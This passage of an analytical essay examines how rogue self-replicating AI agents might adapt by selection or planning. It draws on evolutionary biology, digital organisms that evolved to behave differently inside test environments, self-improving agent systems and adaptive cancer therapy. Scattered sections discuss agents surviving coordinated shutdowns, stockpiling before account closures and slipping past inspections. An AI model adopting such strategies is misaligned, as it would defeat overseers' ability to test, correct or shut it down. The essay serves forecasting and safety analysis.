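Now suppose that the multipliers stay the same, but each agent has good or bad luck independently instead of all agents sharing it. In a large population that follows A, about half the agents leave four copies each and the other half leave 0.2 each on average, so the population multiplies by 2.1 in nearly every period. A population that follows B multiplies by 1.2. After ten periods A has grown about 1,668-fold and B about sixfold, so selection and the planner that maximises expected copies both favour A.

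This depends on how many agents the lineage starts from. If an agent with bad luck has one chance in five of leaving a single copy, a lineage that starts from one agent following A has a 47% chance of eventually dying out, compared with about one in 1,800 for a lineage that starts from ten.

Real dangers will often lie somewhere in between. Suppose a lineage splits itself between two places where good and bad periods occur independently, and rebalances its numbers equally after every period. Both places are bad at once only a quarter of the time. A's typical growth factor then rises from 0.89 to 1.37, and B's only from 1.16 to 1.18, so two places are enough for A to outgrow B. Without the rebalancing, A's numbers in each place would still tend to shrink. The example also assumes that the two places are independent, but a coordinated shutdown would hit both at once.

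In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) worked out which attitudes to individual and shared risks would evolve. In a fixed environment, selection favours the type that maximises its expected number of offspring. In a randomly changing one, the type that prevails is less averse to independent risks than to risks that hit everyone together. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) interpreted this as very little aversion to individual risks in a large population, and strong, logarithmic aversion to shared ones. He thought this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse.

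Robson also found that the evolved type can violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. It may even choose a gamble that looks strictly worse to the individual taking it. Suppose an agent can choose a shared gamble that multiplies its numbers by 4 or 0.2, or an independent one that multiplies them by 3.9 or 0.2, with even odds in both cases. An agent that considers only its own copies in the next period has no reason to take the second. But a large lineage whose members all take the second roughly doubles every period, while one whose members all take the first typically shrinks by about 11%, so selection favours agents that take the second.

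Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, further divide shared risks into those that change birth and death rates and those that suddenly cut the population, which they call natural disasters. For rogue agents, a rise in the price of computing would be the first kind, and a provider closing all their accounts at once would be the second. A forecaster who considered only survival rates, and not which failures happen together, could easily predict the wrong strategy.

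### Where a rational agent would choose differently

In his 1998 essay *Three Differences Between Deliberation and Evolution*, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober called the biologists' method the heuristic of personification. Biologists who use it predict that a trait will evolve if a rational agent trying to maximise fitness would choose it over the alternatives. Sober argued that the heuristic can fail in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate.

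Suppose two replicators meet and each can share spare computing power or withhold it. If both share, each leaves three copies, and if both withhold, each leaves one. If only one shares, it leaves none and the other leaves five. An agent therefore leaves more copies by withholding whatever the other does, five rather than three if the other shares and one rather than none if it withholds. By the principle of dominance, a rational agent withholds.

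Which strategy evolves depends on how often each type meets sharers. If copies start up near their parents and inherit the same rule, sharers will mostly meet other sharers. If sharers meet a sharer nine times in ten and withholders meet one only one time in ten, sharers leave 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 copies on average and withholders leave 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so sharing spreads. If both types are equally likely to meet a sharer, withholders always leave more copies on average. Sober noted that deliberation and evolution lead to the same strategy in this special case.

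Planning and selection disagree here because of the rule by which the planner decides, not because of its goal, options, time span or beliefs. Sober made his conclusion conditional on the dominance principle being correct. Philosophers dispute that principle because of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize alone. Taking both the box and the smaller prize is better whatever the box contains, yet the players who leave the smaller prize end up rich. An agent that meets its own copy is in a similar position, since the copy will probably reason as it does. If the agent treats its own decision as evidence of what the copy will decide, it will share, and planning will again match selection.

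Programs can also arrive at restraint without reasoning about each other. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-replicating programs had to solve tasks together to get energy. They developed and kept strategies that did not destroy other programs, though nobody had written those strategies for them.

### Evolved rules that look like plans

Selection can produce behaviour that most observers would take for planning. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying programs, found an example by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the case.

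Ofria wanted to study how his digital organisms evolve to tolerate harmful mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster, and he needed to keep this advantage out of the results. He therefore made the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and delete any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. The test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

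He changed the test so that its inputs varied as randomly as those in the main environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks that gave them speed only part of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Human strategists who can't recognise an inspection may randomise for much the same reason. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, as it ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

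The organisms had no model of Ofria or of the test, but his attempt to keep fitness constant had created a new selection pressure. Mutants that happened to slow down on the test inputs escaped deletion, and their descendants inherited the behavior.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger study that shows in more detail how such a rule works. Its simulated world was filled with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, for an emulated Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. When two programs met, the system joined them in memory and ran the result. A program copied itself only if its own instructions happened to write it over its partner. Before a possible meeting, a program had to evaluate a formula, such as n² + n, for three inputs. A program that failed had a 30% chance of going on to the meeting.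 One that passed had a 100% chance, minus a penalty for the number of steps it had used.

Copying during the test served no purpose, because the system afterwards discarded the half of memory that received the copy. Copying took between 32 and 46 steps, which at the standard penalty lowered the chance of a meeting by two or three percentage points. Some lineages evolved to copy only in real meetings. Others evolved to halt in the test but keep running in a meeting. Halting only in the test remained a minority strategy, but it became more common as the penalty increased, though the correlation was weak (0.21 across 800 runs).

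The cue was the number in one of the processor's registers, its small internal stores. During the test, the register held the test input, which could be anything from 0 to 15, while in a real meeting it always held zero. A program that branched on whether the number was zero could therefore tell a test from a real meeting fifteen times out of sixteen. In two of the programs that Cicala and colleagues analysed, the copying instruction is hidden inside another instruction. When the number isn't zero, the processor reads those bytes as part of a memory address and nothing happens. When it is zero, the program jumps back to a slightly different starting point, and the same bytes now make it copy itself.

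### How to tell a planner from an evolved rule

To find what controlled the halting, Cicala and colleagues ran each successful program twice, changing only that number. The other half of memory was blank both times, as it is in the test, yet the conditional programs halted in one run and continued in the other, so they were responding to the number rather than the blank space. The programs that skip copying do copy themselves in the middle of a test if the input is zero.

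The same method could work on more capable agents. An investigator could keep the danger but remove its usual sign, or show the sign when there is no danger. An agent following an evolved rule will respond to the sign, while a planner will respond to the danger itself if it has other evidence of whether the danger is present. Without that evidence, the result is harder to interpret, because a planner that has only the sign to go on will behave just like an agent following the rule.

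A suitable response to a situation that no ancestor met is stronger evidence of planning. If a provider announced for the first time that it would close all unverified accounts in a month, and agents that had never lived through a closure began to build reserves, past selection for surviving closures could not explain their behavior. But a general rule such as "save when anything unfamiliar happens" could have evolved in response to other troubles and produced the same behavior, so one success wouldn't settle the matter. Several new situations that called for different responses would be a better test, because one crude rule is unlikely to produce a suitable response to all of them.

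It is also hard to show that a situation is new to an agent built on a language model. Even if none of the agent's ancestors faced an account closure, the model's training text probably contains many stories of businesses that heard of a coming shortage and stocked up, so the agent could be repeating a familiar pattern. This would still differ from selection among the replicators, but it would be weaker evidence of foresight than a response the agent had to work out from the details of its own position.

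The way a change spreads can also help show whether planning or selection produced it. Under selection alone, agents keep their old habits and the population changes because some lineages shrink, whereas planners can change their habits before any of them has failed. Alchian used this difference to criticise economists who sent questionnaires to managers. Every manager might truthfully say that he hadn't adjusted his workforce after a rise in wages, and the average firm would still come to use less labour, because firms that relied heavily on it would be more likely to fail. Asking individuals about their reasons can therefore miss selection completely. An agent's written plan can instead make planning look responsible when it wasn't, since the agent might have copied itself at the same moment without the plan. Changing only a forecast in the agent's notes would show whether the forecast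 affects what the agent does.

Long survival by itself is weak evidence of planning. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Before attributing a rogue lineage's years of survival to careful planning, an investigator would need to know how many lineages had started.

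## How planning speeds up or slows down adaptation

Planning can let a population gain a useful trait without many generations of selection. How much time this saves depends on how agents learn of the trait and whether their copies inherit it. Planning can also slow adaptation, because agents that compensate for poor inherited traits weaken selection against those traits.

### Seven generations or 142

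Suppose one agent in 1,000 carries a useful trait, such as a rule to hold back some computing power for emergencies, and carriers leave 5% more copies than other agents. There are 999 other agents for each carrier, and each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to the rest by 1.05. The trait reaches half the population when that ratio is 1, after t generations:

1.05ᵗ/999 = 1, so t = ln 999/ln 1.05 = 6.907/0.0488 ≈ 142

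Now leave out the 5% advantage. Suppose instead that in each generation 10% of the agents without the trait recognise its value and adopt it, and that their copies inherit it. The share of agents without the trait falls by a tenth each time, and it reaches half when:

0.999 × 0.9ᵗ = 0.5, so t = ln 1.998/ln(1/0.9) = 0.692/0.105 ≈ 6.6

Adoption therefore takes seven generations. If a generation lasts a week, that is seven weeks instead of two years and nine months.

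Most of the difference arises while the trait is rare. In a population of 1,000 with a single carrier, selection can only multiply that carrier, which leaves 1.05 carriers on average after one generation. In the same generation, adoption recruits a tenth of the other agents, which makes about 100 new carriers. Chance slows selection further. If the number of the carrier's surviving copies varies at random around 1.05 (a Poisson distribution), about nine in ten such lineages die out, and the trait can't spread until it arises again.

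The seven-generation figure assumes that agents can work out the trait's value by themselves, or that they all learn of it at once. Suppose instead that each agent without the trait observes one other agent per generation, chosen at random, and has a one-in-ten chance of adopting the trait if the other agent has it. Few agents observe a carrier while carriers are rare, so the trait takes about 72 generations to reach half the population. This is only twice as fast as selection, whereas spreading in seven generations would be twenty times as fast.

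Mistakes can spread just as quickly. Agents might wrongly think a trait is useful when it reduces the number of copies they make by 5%. If 10% of the agents without the trait adopt it each generation, it reaches half the population in eight generations and keeps spreading until the agents notice the mistake. In the Price equation, adoption belongs to the transmission term. Planning speeds up both helpful and harmful changes, so it speeds up adaptation only if the agents are right often enough.

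### Learning, redesigning and borrowing

An agent can pass on what it has learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, compared it with two alternatives in a simulation where agents had to gather resources before they could replicate. An agent's fitness depended on how well its string of bits matched the environment's. Darwinian agents didn't learn. Baldwinian agents learned during their lives, but their offspring didn't inherit what they had learned. Lamarckian agents also learned, and passed their improved strings on to their offspring.

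The Lamarckian agents did best when learning used few resources and the Darwinian agents did best when it used many, with the Baldwinian agents in between. Lamarckian agents also did best in a rapidly changing environment, but the order reversed in a slowly changing one because the agents kept spending resources on learning they rarely needed. For rogue agents, learning would use computing power. On hardware as slow as the television boxes in Anthropic's test, an agent that just copies a file that works well enough might multiply faster than one that spends time thinking.

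An agent can also redesign its successors to have a trait it never had. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the PNAS article by Müller and colleagues, evolvable AI could improve "by design rather than having to wait for random mutations". Suppose one copy in ten carries a random edit and one edit in 10,000 produces the useful trait. A population that makes 1,000 copies per generation will wait 100 generations on average for the first carrier, and the 142 generations begin only after that. A planner can skip the wait for the first carrier if it knows which edit to make, though some planners may be reluctant to alter their successors.

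Borrowing between lineages helps when different lineages have made different discoveries. If copies inherit only from their parent, lineages with different good traits compete, and the traits come together only if one lineage happens to discover both. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tested a way around this in software that improves coding agents. In this system, agents in a group share records of their edits, attempts and failures before each agent rewrites its own code. The baseline was a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent learns only from its own records.

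Weng and colleagues identified nine new tools or functions that drove the improvement. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them, compared with five for the best agent in the baseline. Other branches of the baseline had discovered the missing four, but the best agent had no access to them. The researchers also deliberately put bugs into some agents' code. Agents that could consult a relative without the bugs repaired themselves in 1.4 rounds on average, while isolated agents took five.

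### When a lineage's inheritance is a set of text files

These mechanisms act only on what copies inherit. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay posted to the Alignment Forum in March 2026, considers agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose distinguishing features fit into about 50 kilobytes of text files. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, one of these files describes the agent's personality, values and style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. The agent also writes down what it learns. Such an agent replicates by copying these files and starting another instance. The copy can use the same model or a different one, and the rest of the software is public.

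A mutation here can be as simple as an agent adding a line to its own files. The essay predicts that such agents will split and combine freely, without the sharp boundaries between animal species, and will keep working after most changes. It also predicts that selection will make them better at spreading and more inclined to spread. According to the essay, they are much less dangerous than AI systems that copy their own weights, but likely to appear sooner. It compares them to computer viruses.

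All three mechanisms take little effort for these agents. Inheritance is Lamarckian if a parent passes its notes to its copies, and Baldwinian if each copy starts from the original files and has to learn the same lessons again. An agent can redesign a successor by editing a page of text, and it can borrow from an unrelated agent by pasting in a paragraph. The 10% adoption rate in the earlier example doesn't seem too high for agents that can read one another's files, although nobody has measured the rate in a rogue population.

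Two agents that use the same model have the same underlying abilities, so selection between them can act only on their files. The essay therefore predicts that the model will limit how capable a lineage can become. If the provider releases a better model, all the agents that use it improve together, and none of their lineages gains an advantage over the others. The lessons in those files can also be wrong. An agent that loses a machine to a power cut may record that the loss happened because it copied itself too late, and its descendants will inherit this false explanation along with the good advice.

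*Persona self-replication experiment* describes a persona inherited through model weights. Researchers trained GPT-4o to support a particular persona, which then directed the training of an unmodified GPT-4o and of a different model, Llama 3.3. The persona persisted in the new GPT-4o even without the written instructions that originally defined it. Inheritance through weights could include habits that nobody has put into words. But changing what is inherited requires training, and another lineage can't copy one useful habit from a set of weights as easily as it can copy a paragraph of instructions.

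### Learning that guides selection

Learning can affect evolution even if copies inherit nothing that was learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) tested it with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism had 20 genes, each controlling one possible connection in a small neural network. A gene could be 1 (connection present), 0 (connection absent) or ? (left to learning). Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible arrangements was useful, and an organism with 19 connections right did no better than one with none right. For simplicity, we can assume the correct arrangement is all 1s.

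Each of the 1,000 organisms could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections, stopping when it found the right arrangement. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) gives the fitness formula as 1 + 19n/1,000, where n is the number of guesses left over. Fitness therefore ranged from 1 for an organism that never succeeded to 20 for one born with the right arrangement. An organism with even one 0 could never succeed. One with ten 1s and ten undecided genes had 1,024 possible combinations, so 1,000 guesses gave it a 62% chance of finding the right one.

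Organisms born with more correct genes needed fewer guesses and left more offspring. Offspring inherited their parents' genes with the question marks intact, so nothing a parent had learned passed to them directly. Even so, the 0s disappeared and the 1s became common well before the fiftieth generation, after far fewer than a million organisms. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They compared learning to searching for a needle in a haystack with someone telling the searcher when they are getting close.

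Santos and colleagues showed that a correct set of genes can spread without learning. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that it never would, because mating would break up the set faster than it could spread, but an organism with the full set leaves 20/19 correct offspring on average, just over one. In Santos and colleagues' simulation without learning, the correct set took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. They also calculated that it would need only about 15 generations in an infinite population that reproduced without sex.

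This refutes the claim that the problem is unsolvable without learning, but learning can still be useful. An infinite population contains the right combination from the first generation, whereas a population of 1,000 has about one chance in 1,000 of containing it. The populations without learning also failed in 86 of 100 runs. A rogue population would be finite and might start very small, so individual agents could save it a lot of time by experimenting if useful combinations are rare.

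Hinton and Nowlan noted that learning helps in this way only if evolution would otherwise have trouble finding the answer and the organism can recognise success. They also explained that an animal can't write what it learns into its genes because it would have to reason backwards through its whole development to work out which genetic changes would produce the learned behaviour. An agent that keeps its habits in a text file avoids this problem because it can write what it learns into the file that its copies inherit.

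### Planning that hides inherited differences

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning first guided selection and then weakened it, and many genes remained undecided. An organism with five undecided genes needs about 32 guesses and has a fitness of about 19.4, compared with 20 for an organism with none. Because that advantage is only 3%, selection for fixing the last few genes was weak.

In *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff credit Mayley (1997) with naming this second result the hiding effect. Learning lets individuals with a poor inheritance catch up, so inherited differences have less effect on how many offspring each individual leaves.

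Suppose poorly equipped agents have a fitness of 1.0 and well-equipped agents 1.5. Well-equipped agents then take about 17 generations to rise from one in 1,000 to half the population. If the poorly equipped agents learn to plan around their weaknesses and raise their fitness to 1.4, while the well-equipped agents stay at 1.5, the same rise takes about 100 generations.

Paenke and colleagues derived a test for which effect will occur. Divide each type's fitness with learning by its fitness without learning. If this ratio is larger for the better-equipped types, learning speeds up selection, and if it is smaller, learning slows selection down. In the example, it is 1.4 for the poorly equipped agents and 1.0 for the well-equipped ones, so planning hides the difference. Other kinds of help give other results:

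| Effect of planning | Fitness, poorly equipped | Fitness, well equipped | Generations from 1 in 1,000 to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Lets the poorly equipped catch up | 1.4 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Adds 0.5 to both | 1.5 | 2.0 | 24 |
| Multiplies both by 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 17 |
| Helps the well equipped most | 1.1 | 2.4 | 9 |

Both types in the third row gain 0.5, but selection depends on relative fitness, and 0.5 is a larger proportional gain for an agent that had only 1.0. Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of Plasticity and Learning on Evolution under Directional Selection*, generalized the test to cover developmental accidents as well as learning, and used it to explain why earlier models had disagreed. Mery and Kawecki (2004) found both effects in an experiment with fruit flies.

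In simulations with 100 individuals, Paenke and colleagues found that learning sped up or slowed down adaptation less when individuals learned late in life. A copy that learns to manage without reserves only on its last day has already produced most of its offspring, and its inherited traits determined how many.

Planning can slow selection while speeding up population growth. In the example where the poorly equipped catch up, the population multiplies about 300-fold in 17 generations, whereas without planning it would only double. But 99.7% of the agents are still poorly equipped by then, compared with about half without planning. If their workaround then stops working, perhaps because computing power becomes too expensive to spend on planning, nearly the whole population drops back to a fitness of 1.0. A forecaster who saw only that the agents were thriving would miss this weakness.

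Planning should hide inherited differences among rogue agents when it helps them find substitutes for resources they lack. If planning only works with good notes or spare computing power, it should exaggerate those differences, since the agents that already have such resources will gain the most. It is hard to guess which effect would be more common.

### Search in which a language model proposes the changes

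Developers have already combined planned changes with selection. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, a language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The user typically supplies the evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as the fitness function. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports uses of AlphaEvolve in data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design. An open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

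*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that rewrite themselves. It started with one simple coding agent built around a fixed language model. In each round, an agent from the archive studied records of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

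Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never worked on the next version, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive, and a single bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both. But a language model wrote the changes in all three, so the comparison doesn't measure the advantage of guided changes over random edits. CodeEvolve's comparison doesn't measure it either, because the systems it was compared with also use language models. The results show that guided variation can produce large gains within 80 attempts, but not how many attempts blind variation would need.

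The improvements also carried over to a different model. When both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the model used during the search, the original solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5%. This suggests that a lineage of agents whose identity lies in files could switch models without losing its accumulated improvements.

Researchers have since built several successors:

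- The sharing system built by Weng and colleagues scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, against 56.7% for their Darwin Gödel Machine baseline, and 88.3% against 68.3% on Polyglot. Both systems produced the same number of agents and used the same newer models, so the comparison between them is fair, but the scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones.
- *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to find traits worth passing on. Earlier systems based each change on one agent's attempt.
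- The Huxley-Gödel Machine dates from 2025. As *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, it guides its search by a measure taken over an agent's whole lineage, much as a biologist might measure fitness over several generations.
- *Hyperagents* (2026) starts from a weakness of the original design, which is that getting better at the test helps an agent rewrite itself only if the test is about coding. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own code. The new system can also edit the procedure by which it makes changes, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes.

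As Boudry pointed out, people chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests. They also fixed the rule for picking parents, which the agents couldn't change. Weng and colleagues describe their system as improving "without any human intervention", but they too chose the tests and the rule. Setting the criteria can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out what to reward. These systems therefore show how fast a search can go when a language model proposes changes and people decide what counts as success, but not how a rogue population would evolve, because no one would set a test and agents would succeed only by leaving surviving copies.

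The archive also lets the search continue through temporary setbacks. Twice during the SWE-bench run, at rounds 4 and 56, an ancestor of the eventual winner scored worse than its own parent. The search could still build on it because the selection rule gives every agent in the archive some chance of being chosen, however low its score. A rogue lineage that temporarily got worse in the same way would lose ground to its competitors in every generation until it improved, and it might die out first.

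## What planning can do that selection cannot

Selection among rogue replicators has no archive to preserve a lineage that gets worse before it gets better. A planner can still take a step that looks bad at first, because it expects the step to lead to something better. It can also prepare for an event that none of its ancestors faced, and make several changes at once that help only in combination.

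### Preparing for an event no ancestor met

Selection can prepare a population for a new event only if some agents already carry a trait that happens to help. In Luria and Delbrück's experiment, some bacteria survived a virus because mutations had made them resistant before they were exposed to it.

Suppose an event is coming that will stop every agent without a certain trait, and until then the trait cuts fitness from 1 to 0.9. If one copy in 1,000 gains the trait by chance, a population of 1,000 produces about one new carrier per generation. Each carrier's line shrinks but totals ten agents on average before it dies out (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). The population therefore contains about ten carriers at any time, and they survive the event. If only one copy in a million gains the trait, the chance that the population contains any carriers is at most 1 in 100.

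A planner that expects the event can give the trait to all 1,000 agents. It can also wait until the last generation before the event, so that only one generation has the trait's disadvantage.

### Accepting a loss now for a gain later

Evolved rules can delay reproduction too. Suppose some agents make two copies after a week and then stop running, while others wait two weeks and then make five. After one week, the first kind has doubled and the second has produced nothing. After two weeks, each original agent of the first kind has four descendants still running and each of the second has five, so selection favours waiting. For much the same reason, salmon spend years at sea before they spawn.

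Under selection, a rule of waiting before reproducing spreads only because waiting helped the ancestors of the agents that carry it to leave more copies. If the price of computing is about to halve for the first time, a planner can anticipate the drop and save its resources until then, whereas an evolved habit of saving would help only by luck. A planner can also choose to make fewer copies even if it will never make up the difference later, as people do when they choose to have small families.

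### Two changes that help only together

Suppose an agent could write its notes in a shorter format. This takes one change to the instructions for writing notes and another to the instructions for reading them. With only one of the changes, a copy can't read its parent's notes, and its fitness falls from 1 to 0.9. With both, it saves enough computing power to raise its fitness to 1.5.

Biologists call this arrangement a fitness valley, because a population's fitness has to fall before it can rise. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) describes two ways a population can cross one. In a small population, a harmful change can spread to every member by chance, and the beneficial change can arise later. In a larger population, the beneficial change can arise in one of the few carriers of the harmful one before they die out, so most members never carry the harmful change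 alone. This second route is called stochastic tunnelling.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, each new copy has one chance in 1,000 of gaining each change. As with the disadvantageous trait above, the population will contain about ten agents with only the first change and ten with only the second. Each copy of these twenty agents has one chance in 1,000 of gaining the missing change, so the pair appears about once in 50 generations. If the population starts with neither change, the twenty agents take time to accumulate, and the average wait for the pair is about 60 generations. Half of such populations have it by about generation 45.

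The first agent with both changes leaves 1.5 copies on average, but if the number varies at random (a Poisson distribution), its line still has a 42% chance of dying out. A line that lasts takes about 100 generations on average to appear, and about 17 more to reach half the population. A planner that understands the two changes can make both in a single edit.

The calculation assumes that the population stays at 1,000, that the changes arise independently and never reverse, and that agents don't paste passages from one another's files. It also assumes that no other improvement spreads in the meantime. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) explains why this last assumption matters. When a simple improvement spreads, it leaves fewer agents of the old type in which the pair could arise, and any lineage that crosses the valley faces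 fitter competitors.

The wait changes enormously with the details:

| Case | Approximate wait for the first agent with every change |
|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, two changes, fitness 0.9 with only one | 50 generations |
| The same with 100,000 agents | 3 generations |
| 1,000 agents, two changes, either one fatal alone | 1,000 generations |
| 1,000 agents, three changes, fitness 0.9 with any incomplete set | 1,800 generations |

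Planning therefore has the greatest advantage in small populations and for improvements with many parts that depend on each other. In a very large population, selection finds a simple pair of changes almost as quickly. The planner also has to be right that the two changes work together. If they don't, and their separate reductions in fitness multiply, all its copies will have a fitness of 0.81.

### A physician against a tumour

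In cancer treatment, doctors can plan while tumour cells only adapt, and the results have been measured. When a cancer has spread, doctors usually give the highest drug dose the patient can tolerate until the tumour starts growing again. The tumour often shrinks at first, but then drug-resistant cells take over.

*Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (Staňková, Brown and colleagues, 2018) treats cancer treatment as a game between the physician and the cancer cells. The cells inherit their strategies and can respond only to conditions that they or their ancestors have met, so only the physician can anticipate. The physician also moves first, because selection doesn't favour resistance to a drug until the physician gives it. Economists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game.

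The following scores for the physician are invented, but they show why leading helps:

| Treatment | Tumour mostly sensitive to the drug | Tumour mostly resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous dosing | 10 | 2 |
| Dosing with pauses | 6 | 1 |

Continuous dosing scores higher in both columns, so a physician who considers only the tumour's present state will choose it. Resistant cells then take over, and the score falls to 2. Continuous dosing of a resistant tumour is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If pauses keep the tumour mostly sensitive, a physician who anticipates how the tumour will respond to each strategy is choosing between 2 and 6, and will choose the pauses. In Staňková and colleagues' equations, the leader's calculation has one extra term, for how a dose affects the tumour by changing the cells' resistance.

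A physician who repeats one treatment until it fails gives up the role of leader, because cells that adapt to today's dose are also adapting to next month's. Staňková and colleagues compare this to a dog that runs straight at a squirrel and ends up following it to a tree, whereas a coyote heads for the tree. In *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (2023), Stein, Salvioli and colleagues apply the same theory to fisheries and pest control, and report that constant aggression is often the leader's worst strategy.

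### The abiraterone trial

*Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of the idea at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. The patients were men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. They took abiraterone, a drug that stops the tumour from making its own testosterone. Doctors paused the drug once a patient's PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks tumour size, had fallen to half its starting level, and resumed it when the PSA returned to its starting level.

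Letting a tumour regrow during a break from a drug is a loss now, but it is expected to keep the drug working when the patient takes it again. Resistance uses up a cell's resources, so sensitive cells should outcompete resistant ones while the drug is absent.

Scans showed tumour progression in only one of the first 11 patients during the study. The median time to progression was at least 27 months, compared with about 16.5 months in an earlier 546-patient trial of continuous treatment. The men took 47% of the standard dose on average.

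The update, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, compared 17 patients on the adaptive schedule with 16 who had taken the drug continuously at the same hospital:

| | Adaptive schedule | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median overall survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
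| Still without progression at the last count | 4 | 0 |

These differences are large, but nobody assigned the patients to the two groups at random. The men in the comparison group would have qualified for the trial but received standard treatment. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected that the first report left out other factors that predict how long patients do well on abiraterone. The comparison with the 546 patients was also unfair, since the Moffitt trial accepted only men whose PSA had already halved on the drug. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial had tested adaptive dosing.

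In *Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), the Moffitt team called its controls imperfect and accepted that selection bias could explain the advantage over the larger trial. The team also showed that its two small groups had similar tumour grades and PSA levels. It had planned a randomised study, but by then doctors were giving abiraterone earlier in the disease. The result is promising evidence for adaptive treatment, but a randomised trial could still overturn it.

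### A plan that worked with a wrong number in it

The Moffitt team's forecast was also wrong in an instructive way. Leaving out a scaling factor, its later model gives the growth of the resistant cells as:

growth = r × R × (1 − (R + αS)/K)

Here R and S are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, r is the resistant cells' growth rate, and K is the number of cells the tumour can support. The factor α is how strongly a sensitive cell suppresses the growth of resistant cells, relative to how strongly a resistant cell does. While resistant cells are rare, they decline whenever S is greater than K/α.

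Before the trial, the team put α at about 2, so sensitive cells would have to fill half the available space before resistant ones declined. The model predicted that treatment would fail after two to 20 cycles. Fitting the model to the patients' results gave an α of about 6, which lowers the threshold to a sixth of the space. In simulations with this value, three or four well-timed cycles nearly eliminated the resistant cells. The team concluded that many patients had stayed on the drug too long, because doctors waited for scans to confirm the response and by then too few sensitive cells remained. This conclusion needs a separate test, since it comes from a model fitted to the same patients.

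The plan seems to have worked anyway, because both values of α favour pausing.

The trial also shows that a plan can take little thought to carry out. *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* points out that a physician isn't a real player in the game if the rules for switching treatment are fixed beforehand. Designing the 50% rule took foresight, but anyone who could read a blood test could then have followed it. A rogue agent could likewise work out a rule once and write it into its successors' instructions.

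Later trials have not yet shown whether the approach works. Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive therapy trials for metastatic prostate cancer*, reports on 16 men with an earlier stage of the disease. After a median of six years, the cancer had progressed in fewer than half of them, but this trial had no randomised comparison either. A new trial sets a separate threshold for each patient. ANZUP's *ANZadapt* describes a randomised trial comparing adaptive with continuous treatment, whose patients are still in follow-up. Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (August 2026), in *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer*, report that responses to adaptive treatment vary widely, and propose predicting them from the first cycle.

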